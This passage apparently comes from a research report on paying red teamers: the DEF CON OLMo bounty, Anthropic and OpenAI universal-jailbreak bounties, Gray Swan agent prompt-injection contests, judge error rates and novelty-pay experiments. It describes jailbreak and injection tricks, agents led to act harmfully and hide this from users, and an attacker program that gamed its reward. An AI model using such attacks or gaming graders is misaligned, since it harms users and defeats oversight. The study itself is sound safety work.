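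They also report a way to make the items less odd. In the project on positive and negative texts, some workers edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model, while others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied in their language than the others.

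## Paying for a pattern of failure: the DEF CON bounty on OLMo and universal-jailbreak bounties

The bonuses for fooling a classifier paid for individual errors. A developer who already knows that a chatbot sometimes misbehaves learns little from one more example. Evidence that a whole class of requests makes it misbehave is more useful but takes longer to gather, and a red teamer who earns the same for a single example has no reason to do the extra work.

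In August 2024, 495 people looked for such evidence at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The target was OLMo, an openly published language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and replies. In two days, participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

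### Disproving the documentation

AI Village, which hosted the event, had run a contest at DEF CON the year before in which people looked for single examples of bad behaviour. This time, it asked participants to attack the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled OLMo's card with claims the model couldn't meet. Participants could show that the model failed more often than the card stated, or that it was unsafe for a use the card allowed.

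A "vendor panel" judged the reports. Its members came from the Allen Institute and from the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation that worked on OLMo's safety program. Under the basic payment rule in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a finder earned a bounty if their report led the panel to change the documentation.

The panel graded each report on significance, evidence and consistency, which AI Village's *Rubric* defines. Significance could be low, a "concern" or a "violation" of the model card, and only a violation justified changing the card or the model. The evidence grade depended on how the finder had chosen the prompts, what she had done to them and how many she had run. The consistency grade depended on whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and the best grade was "unknown", for behaviour that nobody had tested. Finders could also challenge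 an existing test result, but the panel then wanted stronger proof.

### A small bounty and a large one

AI Village had told participants that it wasn't interested in small collections of jailbreaks. Most participants tried to get past the filter anyway, and many sent a single prompt that had worked once. The panel rejected these reports at first. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the organisers raised the full bounty tenfold, to $500, after half a day of judging and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. They then reviewed all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

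The $50 bounty rewarded beginners' effort but was easy to exploit. A trick that gets one harmful request past a filter often works on others, and each new request could earn another $50. A finder with a working trick who needed ten minutes per write-up would earn $300 an hour, compared with $62.50 an hour for a $500 report that took eight hours. Two hundred small bounties would also have emptied the prize pool. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a general failure.

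One participant, Farley, earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. He won two bounties of $500, seven of $50 and a $1,000 prize for the greatest body of work. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he says that he was used to reporting faults in websites, was fairly new to language models and had to ask the judges what a model card was.

Farley submitted six reports on the first day, and four had earned small bounties by closing time. That evening he learned that jailbreaks no longer qualified for $50. He spent much of the night running 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m. The panel wanted more data, and after further revisions he earned his first $500. The model card now stated that one way of altering prompts reduced the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to 66–72%. His second large bounty was for a pattern in how the model handled requests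 about cybercrime.

McGregor and colleagues believe that Farley would have given up without the early $50 payments, and would not have won the large bounties without the stricter rule. That is plausible, but it is the judges' opinion about one man. Farley advised future participants to submit anything unusual that they could reproduce, because "at worst, the judges will say no." He was right, since a finder whose report was rejected lost only the time spent on it. But rejected reports also took up the judges' time, and they had 200 reports to review.

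### How many failures are enough

AI Village pointed out that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a finder needs only about 100 guesses to catch it misbehaving. The failure is real, but it is expected from the documentation. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) adds that a model that refuses 99% of prompts for toxic text will still produce billions of toxic replies. If every such prompt counted as a separate fault, the developer might have to report them all, even if they had a single cause.

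A finder therefore has to show that failures are more common than the documented rate would produce by luck. If r is the documented failure rate and n the number of independent trials, the chance of at least k failures is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. By a common convention, a result is convincing if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time. The table applies this test to a model that should refuse 90% of malicious requests and so fail on 10%. The last two columns give the chance that a finder will reach the required number of failures if the true failure rate is 15% or 30%.

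| Trials | Failures expected at 10% | Failures needed | Chance of success if true rate is 15% | Chance of success if true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 17% | 76% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 21% | 96% |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 43% | over 99% |

A finder needs at least five failures in 20 trials, because a model that meets its documented rate produces four or more 13% of the time, but five or more only 4.3% of the time. Farley's refusal rates of 66% to 72% correspond to 28 to 34 failures per 100 trials, well above the 16 required. Small departures from the documented rate are much harder to prove. Even with 100 trials, a finder who has correctly spotted that the true failure rate is 15% will fail to prove a departure more often than not.

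The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not. If some prompts nearly always work and others nearly never do, running each of them again adds little. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how alike the runs of one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different prompts) to 1 (always the same result). Farley's first large report contained 500 runs, 25 for each prompt. If ρ was 0.5, they were worth about 38 independent trials, and if ρ was 1, only 20. This is a good reason for the panel's demand for at least 20 different prompts. Farley came to think that a solid case needed 100.

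A finder who tries many tricks can also pass the test by luck. Someone who tests 20 useless tricks on 20 prompts each has a 59% chance that at least one will produce five failures. If she reports only that trick, she draws a wrong conclusion from accurate numbers. A judge can guard against this by running the trick on new prompts. Running the same prompts with and without the trick also helps, since the documented rate may come from requests that are easier to refuse.

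The winner of the prize for the best single report avoided some of these problems by choosing a use that the model card didn't mention. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that the winner first thought of getting OLMo to agree with common legal misconceptions, but this meant reading every reply closely. The winner then asked for summaries of laws that did not exist, so any summary had to be false. The panel liked the first eight prompts but asked for 20. The winner added 12 more, and the report led to a warning in the model card that OLMo's advice was no substitute for a qualified professional's.

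### Logs and layers of review

The event's software recorded every prompt and reply. McGregor and colleagues note that finders therefore couldn't run a prompt many times and show the judges only the failures. The logs also showed whether a reply was genuine.

Logs don't show whether a reply was harmful, and the software gave finders no way to mark each reply as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their counts in free text. The panel spot-checked reports and found several whose arguments did not match the data. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel checked, or whether the mismatches looked like carelessness or fraud. They would bar finders who submit such reports from a commercial program, and they consider a tool for labelling replies the most valuable improvement an organiser could make.

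To save time, the panel reviewed reports in layers and did the expensive checks only on those that passed the cheap ones. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant, often with a standard reply. This handles weak reports well, but the thorough checks then fall only on reports that already look good, and the panel still has to do them for a polished fabrication to be caught. (A later section explains how random checks with penalties can discourage false reports without checking all of them.)

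Reputation can reduce the number of weak reports that finders submit. Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the submissions, uses finders' records to decide which programs they can join, and this motivated some participants. An organiser can also ask for more evidence on the submission form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Long forms make submitting more work for honest finders as well as for dishonest ones.

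Even with these measures, the judging was hard. Whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, or on local law and custom, and the panel had legal experts on hand. It struggled with replies in Japanese and Korean, and from the second day it accepted only English. While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had set up WildGuard more leniently than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the reply. Some of the jailbreaks may therefore have worked because of the event's setup.

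### When the vendor is the judge

The panel members represented the model's developer and its safety program. They decided what the documentation promised, whether a participant had disproved it and whether to pay her. Paying a bounty meant admitting that the documentation was wrong or incomplete, which gives a vendor a reason to reject good reports.

A vendor can also avoid paying by making fewer definite claims in its documentation, which leaves finders with less to disprove. OLMo's card was easier to attack because the organisers had written it for that purpose. Even so, after the report on legal advice, the panel changed the card to rule out that use, so later examples would no longer count as violations. The warning was useful to people who read it, but the model could still invent laws.

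AI Village let finders appeal disputed decisions to independent experts and promised to publish every report, appeal and model reply. It warned that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides." Volunteers helped finders argue their cases. The panel doesn't seem to have been stingy, since it paid out about three-quarters of the prize pool and accepted a tenfold increase in the main bounty. But a non-profit institute with an open model at a public event has less to lose than a company with a product to sell.

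Outsiders have much less evidence when a company keeps its bounty decisions private. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that the average recent payment was $250, the minimum. The essay mainly attributes this to the systems already being fairly robust. It adds that OpenAI might be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money, and that outsiders can't tell because the company doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why.

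### One method for a whole set of questions

AI companies have also paid for general failures by asking for a universal jailbreak. The finder has to make one method work on every question in a fixed set, rather than estimate a failure rate. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, and defined "universal" as getting answers to a set number of harmful questions.

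The test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* used ten questions about such weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 of them as active. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra filters on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic first had a version of the model without safety training answer the questions, and used those answers to write a marking scheme for each question. A language model then scored each finder's result, giving points for each expected item it contained. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unrestricted answers, and the payment rose with the number of questions passed.

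For most of the program, finders could submit once, learn which answers had passed and try once more. None of the 113 reports they submitted passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed more than five. The company paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about hours worked. Each survey paid $50 regardless of the hours reported, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so bounty income averaged about $20 an hour.

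The most successful finders had mainly exploited the marking scheme. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that collected points through their length. Both kinds of submission are borderline. When Anthropic gave a random sample of the program's prompts to the model without safety training, only about 16% of the answers passed. *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that finders had changed the questions so much that even a fully cooperative model didn't supply what the marking scheme required. The half-detail threshold also gave finders no financial reason to seek a more complete answer once they had passed.

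One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after a filter had flagged the reply. This would be a false accept if the bounty were meant to estimate how well the filters recognise harmful text, but it is a real and useful finding for a company that plans to release the whole system. A bounty's success criterion should make clear whether it is meant to test the filters' recognition of harmful text or the whole system.

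### The February 2025 contest

Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its online summary of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

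Claude graded each answer by comparing it with an unrestricted model's answer. Four entrants passed all eight questions, all on the sixth or seventh day, but passing the automated judge did not make a method universal. Anthropic decided that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the entrant had supplied parts of the answer to the last question and had changed the method considerably for some others. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic owed $30,000 under the announced rules but paid $55,000 so that all four received something. This counts against the suspicion that a company acting as judge will always pay as little as possible.

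The automated judge also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a rerun would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected participants had submitted again, and Anthropic regraded the answers of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

### What all-or-nothing prizes lose

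Later programs kept the format and raised the top prize. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for attacks on filters the company had not yet released. OpenAI started with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and followed it with *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

| Program | Questions | Top reward | Payment for less than a universal jailbreak |
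|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | 10 | $15,000 | Rises with the number of questions passed |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 8 | $20,000 | $10,000 to the first to pass all eight by any method |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 to the first team to pass all ten with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
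| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

Requiring success on every question makes fabrication much harder. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and its errors are independent, a worthless entry passes all ten questions about once in ten million tries. But the rule also rejects many real jailbreaks. If the judge recognises 95% of good answers, a real universal jailbreak passes all ten only 60% of the time, so honest finders need a retry or an appeal. The errors also may not be independent, because someone who has learned to exploit the marking scheme on one question can probably do it on the next.

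Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had aimed for a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason was that making the kind of weapon the questions were about takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. But steps are rarely independent, and an attacker may already know some of them or find them elsewhere, so a partial jailbreak could supply the one step still missing.

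Under these rules, someone with a partial jailbreak that passes seven of OpenAI's ten questions also doesn't know whether reporting it will earn anything. She might hold it back and try to extend it, and if she gives up, OpenAI may never hear about it. Even if she reports it, the public may not find out, because OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the ChatGPT agent program covered all prompts, replies and findings.

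Anthropic's first program avoided much of this loss by paying for each question passed. None of its 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, but the hardest question was passed in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

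## Prizes decided by automated judges: the 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Anthropic had four winning entries to examine after its February 2025 contest. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held a much larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It produced over 62,000 accepted attacks, far too many for people to check one by one. The sponsors included several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

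*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 language models in 44 scenarios. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools as well as reply, though the tools were simulated. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it disclose someone else's record. The organisers hid the models' names. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues measure success per user session instead, which gives an average of 12.7%.

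The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.80 per accepted attack. Several leaderboards rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a target. Paying for totals encourages people to reuse what works. Zou and colleagues report that one attack worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash with little changed except the harmful request, so its finder could collect about two dozen successes on that model alone. Such a general attack is also more useful to a developer than most single successes. Red teamers who held back a working attack, a risk described in the first section, could lose the prizes for speed and first breaks.

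### Programs, models and appeals

For some scenarios, a short program checked what the agent had done. For example, if the goal was to overwrite another user's details in a database, the program checked whether the agent had used the writing tool on a user ID other than the current user's. For goals that a program couldn't easily check, such as getting the agent to speak a forbidden language, three language models judged the attempt by majority vote, using the whole conversation, the agent's instructions and the success criterion. Some scenarios used both methods.

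A finder whose attack was rejected could appeal a limited number of times a day. Zou and colleagues describe these appeals in two ways. In the main text, the UK institute and its US counterpart coordinate the judging, and human experts are available for appeals that need detailed review. In an appendix, a stronger language model reviews each appeal first, and the finder can ask for a person from the UK institute only if that model also rejects the attack. The two accounts may describe the same process, but people would review far fewer appeals under the second.

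Either way, appeals corrected only rejections of real successes, because finders had no reason to contest a false success that the judges had accepted. The extra steps could only add to the number of accepted attacks, including false ones.

### Successes in letter only

Zou and colleagues read a subset of the submissions and found some that had passed without meeting the success criterion. In one scenario, the agent had instructions not to speak French. A participant asked it to repeat the French word "week-end" 100 times, and the repetition made the reply long enough to pass.

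In another scenario, participants had to make a sales agent knowingly break a $35 price limit on insulin by selling 1,250 vials for at least $350 each. One participant told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual. The agent made the sale, but it took the price to be within the limit, so it had not knowingly broken it. Other participants supplied forbidden text themselves, in another language or in code, and had the agent give it back. The competition's rules prohibited this, but the judges sometimes missed it.

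The outputs in these borderline submissions were real, so the logs that protected the DEF CON organisers from invented transcripts would not have exposed them. This kind of gaming also doesn't require a dishonest person. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacking program that was trained with rewards for high scores. Against one defence, it learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing that the defence was weak.

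Zou and colleagues don't report the number of false accepts, but they used a stricter judge to select attacks for a reusable test of other models. Its instructions excluded content that the finder had already supplied in any form, and actions that the agent took because the finder had deceived it. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, with a 1 if any criterion failed, and was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure. The researchers took up to five passing attacks for each pair of scenario and model, 4,700 in all.

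At five attacks for each pairing of the 44 scenarios and 22 models, the maximum was 4,840, so nearly every pair must have had five attacks that satisfied the stricter judge. This supports the paper's claim that all the models were vulnerable. It is much weaker evidence that the prizes went to real successes, because the average pair had 64 accepted successes and could have supplied five good ones even if most of the 64 were false. Using such a strict judge to award prizes could also deny them to people who found real attacks, whereas a researcher with dozens of attacks to choose from loses little by discarding a good one.

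### Trying until the judge errs

Participants made about 900 attempts each on average, which gave the judges many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts a share f of failed attacks. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n failed attacks passes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attacks (f = 5%), a finder who submits 20 variants of a failed attack has a 64% chance of at least one false accept (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 variants, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance to 5% over 20 variants, an organiser would need a judge that wrongly accepts only about one failed attack in 400.

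A majority vote can reduce false accepts. If three judges each wrongly accept 5% of failures and err independently, a majority wrongly accepts only 0.7%, and the chance of a false accept in 20 variants falls to 14%. But language models often make the same mistakes, and if the three judges always erred together, the vote would be no more accurate than a single judge. A later section covers statistical models of such shared errors.

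A judge's errors on variants of the same attack are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts half the variants of one attack in ten and none of the variants of the other nine. The average false-accept rate is still 5%, but someone who submits 20 variants of a single attack has only about a 10% chance of getting one accepted. With one variant each of 20 different attacks, the chance is again 64%.

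This dependence doesn't save the organiser any money if each success earns the same amount, because twenty variants still produce one false accept on average. With a blind spot, nine finders in ten get none and the tenth gets about ten. That finder also learns which trick works and can keep using it until somebody notices. Dependence can save money if only the first break earns a prize, because later false accepts then earn nothing.

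If the judges assessed all 1.8 million attempts in the competition, they wrongly accepted at most about 3.4% of the failures on average, since that rate would account for all 62,000 reported successes. Even a 1% rate would make about 17,600 of those successes false, or 28%. The average is also a poor guide to how well the judges handled deliberate gaming, because many failed attempts probably ended in a plain refusal, which is easy to judge.

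### Measured error rates

Automated judges have done fairly well in some tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 examples, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88%. Another judge wrongly counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. The work recommends keeping such errors low even if this means missing some real jailbreaks, which is sensible for a researcher but less attractive to a red teamer waiting for payment.

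*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 outputs. One judge was a classifier trained for this job, and the other three were small general-purpose language models. Gao's figures imply that people labelled 270 outputs harmful and 326 harmless, and the false-accept rates below are calculated using those counts. The last column assumes independent errors.

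| Judge | Harmful outputs recognised | Harmless outputs wrongly accepted | Chance of a false accept in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 12% |

The two Qwen models rarely accept a harmless output because they reject almost everything. A finder with a real success would have less than one chance in five of being paid, and might not bother to report it. With the classifier as judge, nearly every honest finder would be paid, but so would nearly everyone who made 20 failed attempts. Organisers can use much stronger models, so the figures are more a warning about unchecked judges than an estimate of the errors in Gray Swan's competition.

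*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four specialised judges on outputs that various attacks had drawn from four open models. People labelled 6,642 outputs, all of which another automated judge had already called harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals. On a sample with equal numbers of outputs that people had labelled harmful and harmless, the four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The result shows how poorly one automated judge can check outputs that another has already called harmful. The same judges would be right more often over a whole contest, which would include the plain refusals.

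Schwinn and colleagues also found that repeated tries can distort a comparison. One attack method makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, so it has many chances to find an output that the judge wrongly accepts. It had the highest success rate in one comparison, but ranked last after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision (the share of accepted outputs that people also considered harmful). They recommend collecting several accepted outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This works well against random errors, but not against a finder who has discovered a blind spot in the judge, because that finder can produce several accepted outputs as easily as one.

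### Later competitions

Gray Swan changed the judging for its next agent competition, held in late 2025. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people competed for $40,000 and succeeded 8,648 times against 13 models. Finders planted text in material the agent would read, such as an email or a file. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user.

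In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, with a score above 7 needed on every criterion. The organisers removed the planted text before passing the conversation to this judge. In the earlier competition, the judges had received the whole conversation, so a finder could have included a passage meant to sway them. Removing the text prevents this, but it would also make it harder to notice that a finder had supplied forbidden content in code, though that matters less when success depends on an action.

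Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and see the agent's reply before deciding whether to request a verdict. They requested verdicts on about 68,000 of 272,000 attempts, and the judge accepted 13% of those it reviewed. This reduces accidental false accepts because participants can leave out obvious failures. It does less to stop deliberate gaming, since a participant can wait for a reply that looks likely to be one the judge will wrongly accept.

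Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their results, but changing one character made a submission count as new. One participant had 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios. Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, though at least half of those against the Claude and GPT families still worked. The competition had judged each attack only once, so participants could get credit for attacks that rarely work.

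*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August. Gray Swan then ran a three-week public bounty with large prizes for attacks on agents set up as they are in real products.

### The shortest prompt and the shared pot

Organisers can also change what a success is worth. The $200 prizes for the shortest prompt in *The Attacker Moves Second* discourage mass production, because resubmitting an attack with one noun changed earns nothing. They also discourage sharing, because a rival can take the prize by trimming a few words from a shared prompt.

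The contest's larger prizes depended on points, and shorter prompts earned only slightly more of them. A successful prompt scored 5,000 points minus its number of tokens, so cutting it from 100 tokens to 50 raised its score by about 1%. If scores added up across challenges, a competitor gained far more by solving another challenge than by shortening a prompt.

Rewarding the shortest accepted prompt favours entries that exploit errors in the judging. A real attack needs enough words to change what the model does, while one that exploits a gap in the scoring may need very few. Once such an entry is in the lead, no real attack may be able to beat it. The contest reduced this risk by having a program check that the agent had completed both the user's task and the attacker's, though the program still made mistakes. An organiser could also let competitors challenge the leading entry, since they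 would stand to gain $200 by exposing a false one.

OpenAI's pooled bounty discourages workers from sharing tricks. It also removes the reward for volume, because a worker earns nothing by breaking the same target again. But since the winners split the pot, a false accept is worth most on the hardest target, where a worker who only fooled the grading program might collect all of it.

Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each grading program on sample replies that should pass or fail and then reviewing the programs by hand. About 0.2% of attempts succeeded against the strongest system, so the programs can't have wrongly accepted much more than that. But workers made an average of 43 attempts per assignment, so an error rate of 0.2% would produce a false success in about 8% of assignments. Only 7.1% of assignments succeeded at all. Nothing suggests that these successes were false,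 but when a target is this hard to break, even an error rate that low could account for every bounty paid.

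## Paying by harm score and novelty: two controlled experiments

Gray Swan changed its targets, rules and judges from one competition to the next, so we can't tell what effect any payment rule had by comparing the results. Experiments can measure that effect by randomly assigning finders to payment rules. In 2025, Rehse and colleagues ran two such experiments to test part of a proposal they had published the year before.

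### Red teaming as a designed market

The proposal appeared in April 2024, just after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The Act requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but left the details to later codes and standards. Rehse and colleagues treated working out those details as a problem in market design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested people to produce the result an organiser wants. In this case, the organiser wants information about how a model fails.

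Finders would earn a reward g(harm, novelty), which rises with how severe a failure is and how much it differs from earlier ones. The harm term directs effort towards the worst failures. The novelty term coordinates the crowd by reducing the reward for failures that somebody has already reported. Software bug bounties use rules about duplicates for the same purpose, as the next section describes. Separate judges would check that the input fits the agreed use of the model and that the output is unwanted, and would rate its severity.

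The developer would pay for all this, as companies pay for their own financial audits. Finders earn money only when they succeed, so a model that its developer has already tested well costs less to red team. But as with audits, the developer would also hire the organiser, which would give it a reason to rehire one that finds little. The proposal gives no formula for paying the judges.

Rehse and colleagues want the exercise to measure how much money or skill it takes to make a model misbehave in a particular use. Paying for novelty makes that harder to measure. As finders report the obvious failures, each new one takes more work to find, so the cost per finding rises even though the model hasn't changed. The costs for two models would be comparable only after similar amounts of testing.

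### The pay formulas

The first experiment, in April 2025, had 521 participants, and the second, in July, had 554. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, lived in the United States and had agreed to see harmful content. They earned an average of £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in July. The finished version of the paper, a chapter in Walter's *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives the total number of participants as 1,075, but an unfinished draft from September 2025 also gives it as "over 200".

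Each participant had three conversations with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. OpenAI's moderation program scored every reply from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing), and the participant saw the score immediately. The bonus was based on the reply from each conversation that was worth the most under the participant's pay formula.

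To measure novelty, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two replies x and y is

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A reply's novelty was its distance to the nearest earlier reply from anyone in the same group, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation left out replies from the same conversation, so participants could refine an attack without lowering their own score.

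The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a control group, which saw only harassment scores and earned a bonus based on those alone. The others saw harassment and novelty scores and earned a bonus based on the product of the two. In the April experiment, novelty scores ran from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could never earn more than the control group for the same reply. In the July experiment, the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2, so the novelty group could never earn less.

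The table shows what each formula gives for a reply with a harassment score (h) of 0.5 and a novelty score (n) of 0.4, assuming that the full bonus B is £1 and that the July rescaling simply added 1.

| Group | Bonus | Pay for this reply | Gain from 0.1 more harassment | Gain from 0.1 more novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, both experiments | B × h | 50p | 10p | 0p |
| Novelty, April | B × h × n | 20p | 4p | 5p |
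| Novelty, July | B × h × (1 + n) | 70p | 14p | 5p |

An exact copy of an earlier reply, with a novelty of 0, earned nothing under the April formula. Under the July formula it earned as much as in the control group, so finders could ignore novelty without earning less than that group.

### Novelty pay lowered the combined score

Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their main hypothesis that the novelty group would do better on the combined score, harassment times novelty. They took the highest combined score for a reply in each of a participant's three conversations, then averaged the three.

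| Average score | April, control | April, novelty | July, control | July, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty group's combined score was about a fifth lower in both experiments. Its replies were not significantly more novel, and they were 22% to 28% less harassing.

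The researchers reversed the hypothesis and tested whether the control group did better, which gave p-values (the chance of a difference this large if the pay rule had no effect) of 0.025 and 0.037. Reversing a one-sided hypothesis after it has failed makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, gave 0.050 and 0.074, so the July result misses the usual 5% threshold. The novelty scores within a group also depend on one another, because one person's discovery lowers the score of anyone who later finds something similar. The drop in harassment is firmer evidence, because this dependence affects it much less and its two-sided p-values were 0.005 and 0.016.

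In April, the novelty group had less to gain from each improvement in harassment and sent fewer messages per conversation than the control group (8.5 versus 9.3). Either difference might explain the April result. Neither explains the July result, because the novelty group then had more to gain from harassment and sent about as many messages as the control group.

Walter concludes that participants struggled to pursue two goals at once. As evidence, the chapter reports that the novelty group generally got replies that were less harassing than the control group's, even when both used the same kind of approach. But the experiments didn't measure mental effort, and the two groups differed in both what they saw and how they were paid. A third group that saw novelty scores but earned nothing for them would have separated the effect of seeing the scores from the effect of being paid for them.

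Multiplying the scores also meant that novelty was worth almost nothing to people who couldn't elicit harassment. With a £1 bonus, someone whose best reply had a harassment score of 0.02 could gain at most 2p from novelty. Many replies scored close to zero, so for much of the crowd the novelty score on the screen may have been more of a distraction than an incentive.

### Varied prompts, similar replies

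Novelty pay made the prompts slightly more varied. Walter measured variety as the average distance between a prompt and the centre of its group's prompts. In April this was 0.924 in the novelty group and 0.921 in the control group, and the July difference was half as large. Both differences were statistically significant, but an organiser would hardly notice them. By the same measure, the replies were also slightly more varied under novelty pay, with one-sided p-values of 0.048 in April and 0.093 in July.

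Paying for originality has worked better when people control the final text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Some competed for bonuses for the most original work, while others earned them for technical quality. Among those using AI, originality bonuses made the pitches clearly more diverse and had a similar but non-significant effect on the stories. Technical quality fell somewhat. Much of the added variety seems to have come from the writers' own edits. A red teamer can't edit the model's reply, and if she changes her prompt, the model may still give much the same one.

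The novelty score may also reward changes of topic rather than new faults, because it compares what replies are about, not why the model produced them. If the earlier replies concerned politics, an insult about sport counts as novel even if the same trick produced it. Walter found that average novelty stayed between about 0.33 and 0.43 whichever approach participants used, whereas harassment varied widely between approaches. A finder with one working trick could therefore earn novelty pay by changing the subject, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers filled in their templates. Conversely, two unrelated faults that produced similar insults would count as near-duplicates.

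### Results above a minimum level of harm

The results change when the analysis leaves out replies with low harassment scores. Walter tried four minimum scores, from 0.10 to 0.75, in each experiment. The novelty group's remaining replies were significantly more novel in seven of the eight comparisons and had a significantly higher combined score in four. The differences were small. With a minimum of 0.50, average novelty rose from 0.406 to 0.425 in April and from 0.403 to 0.419 in July.

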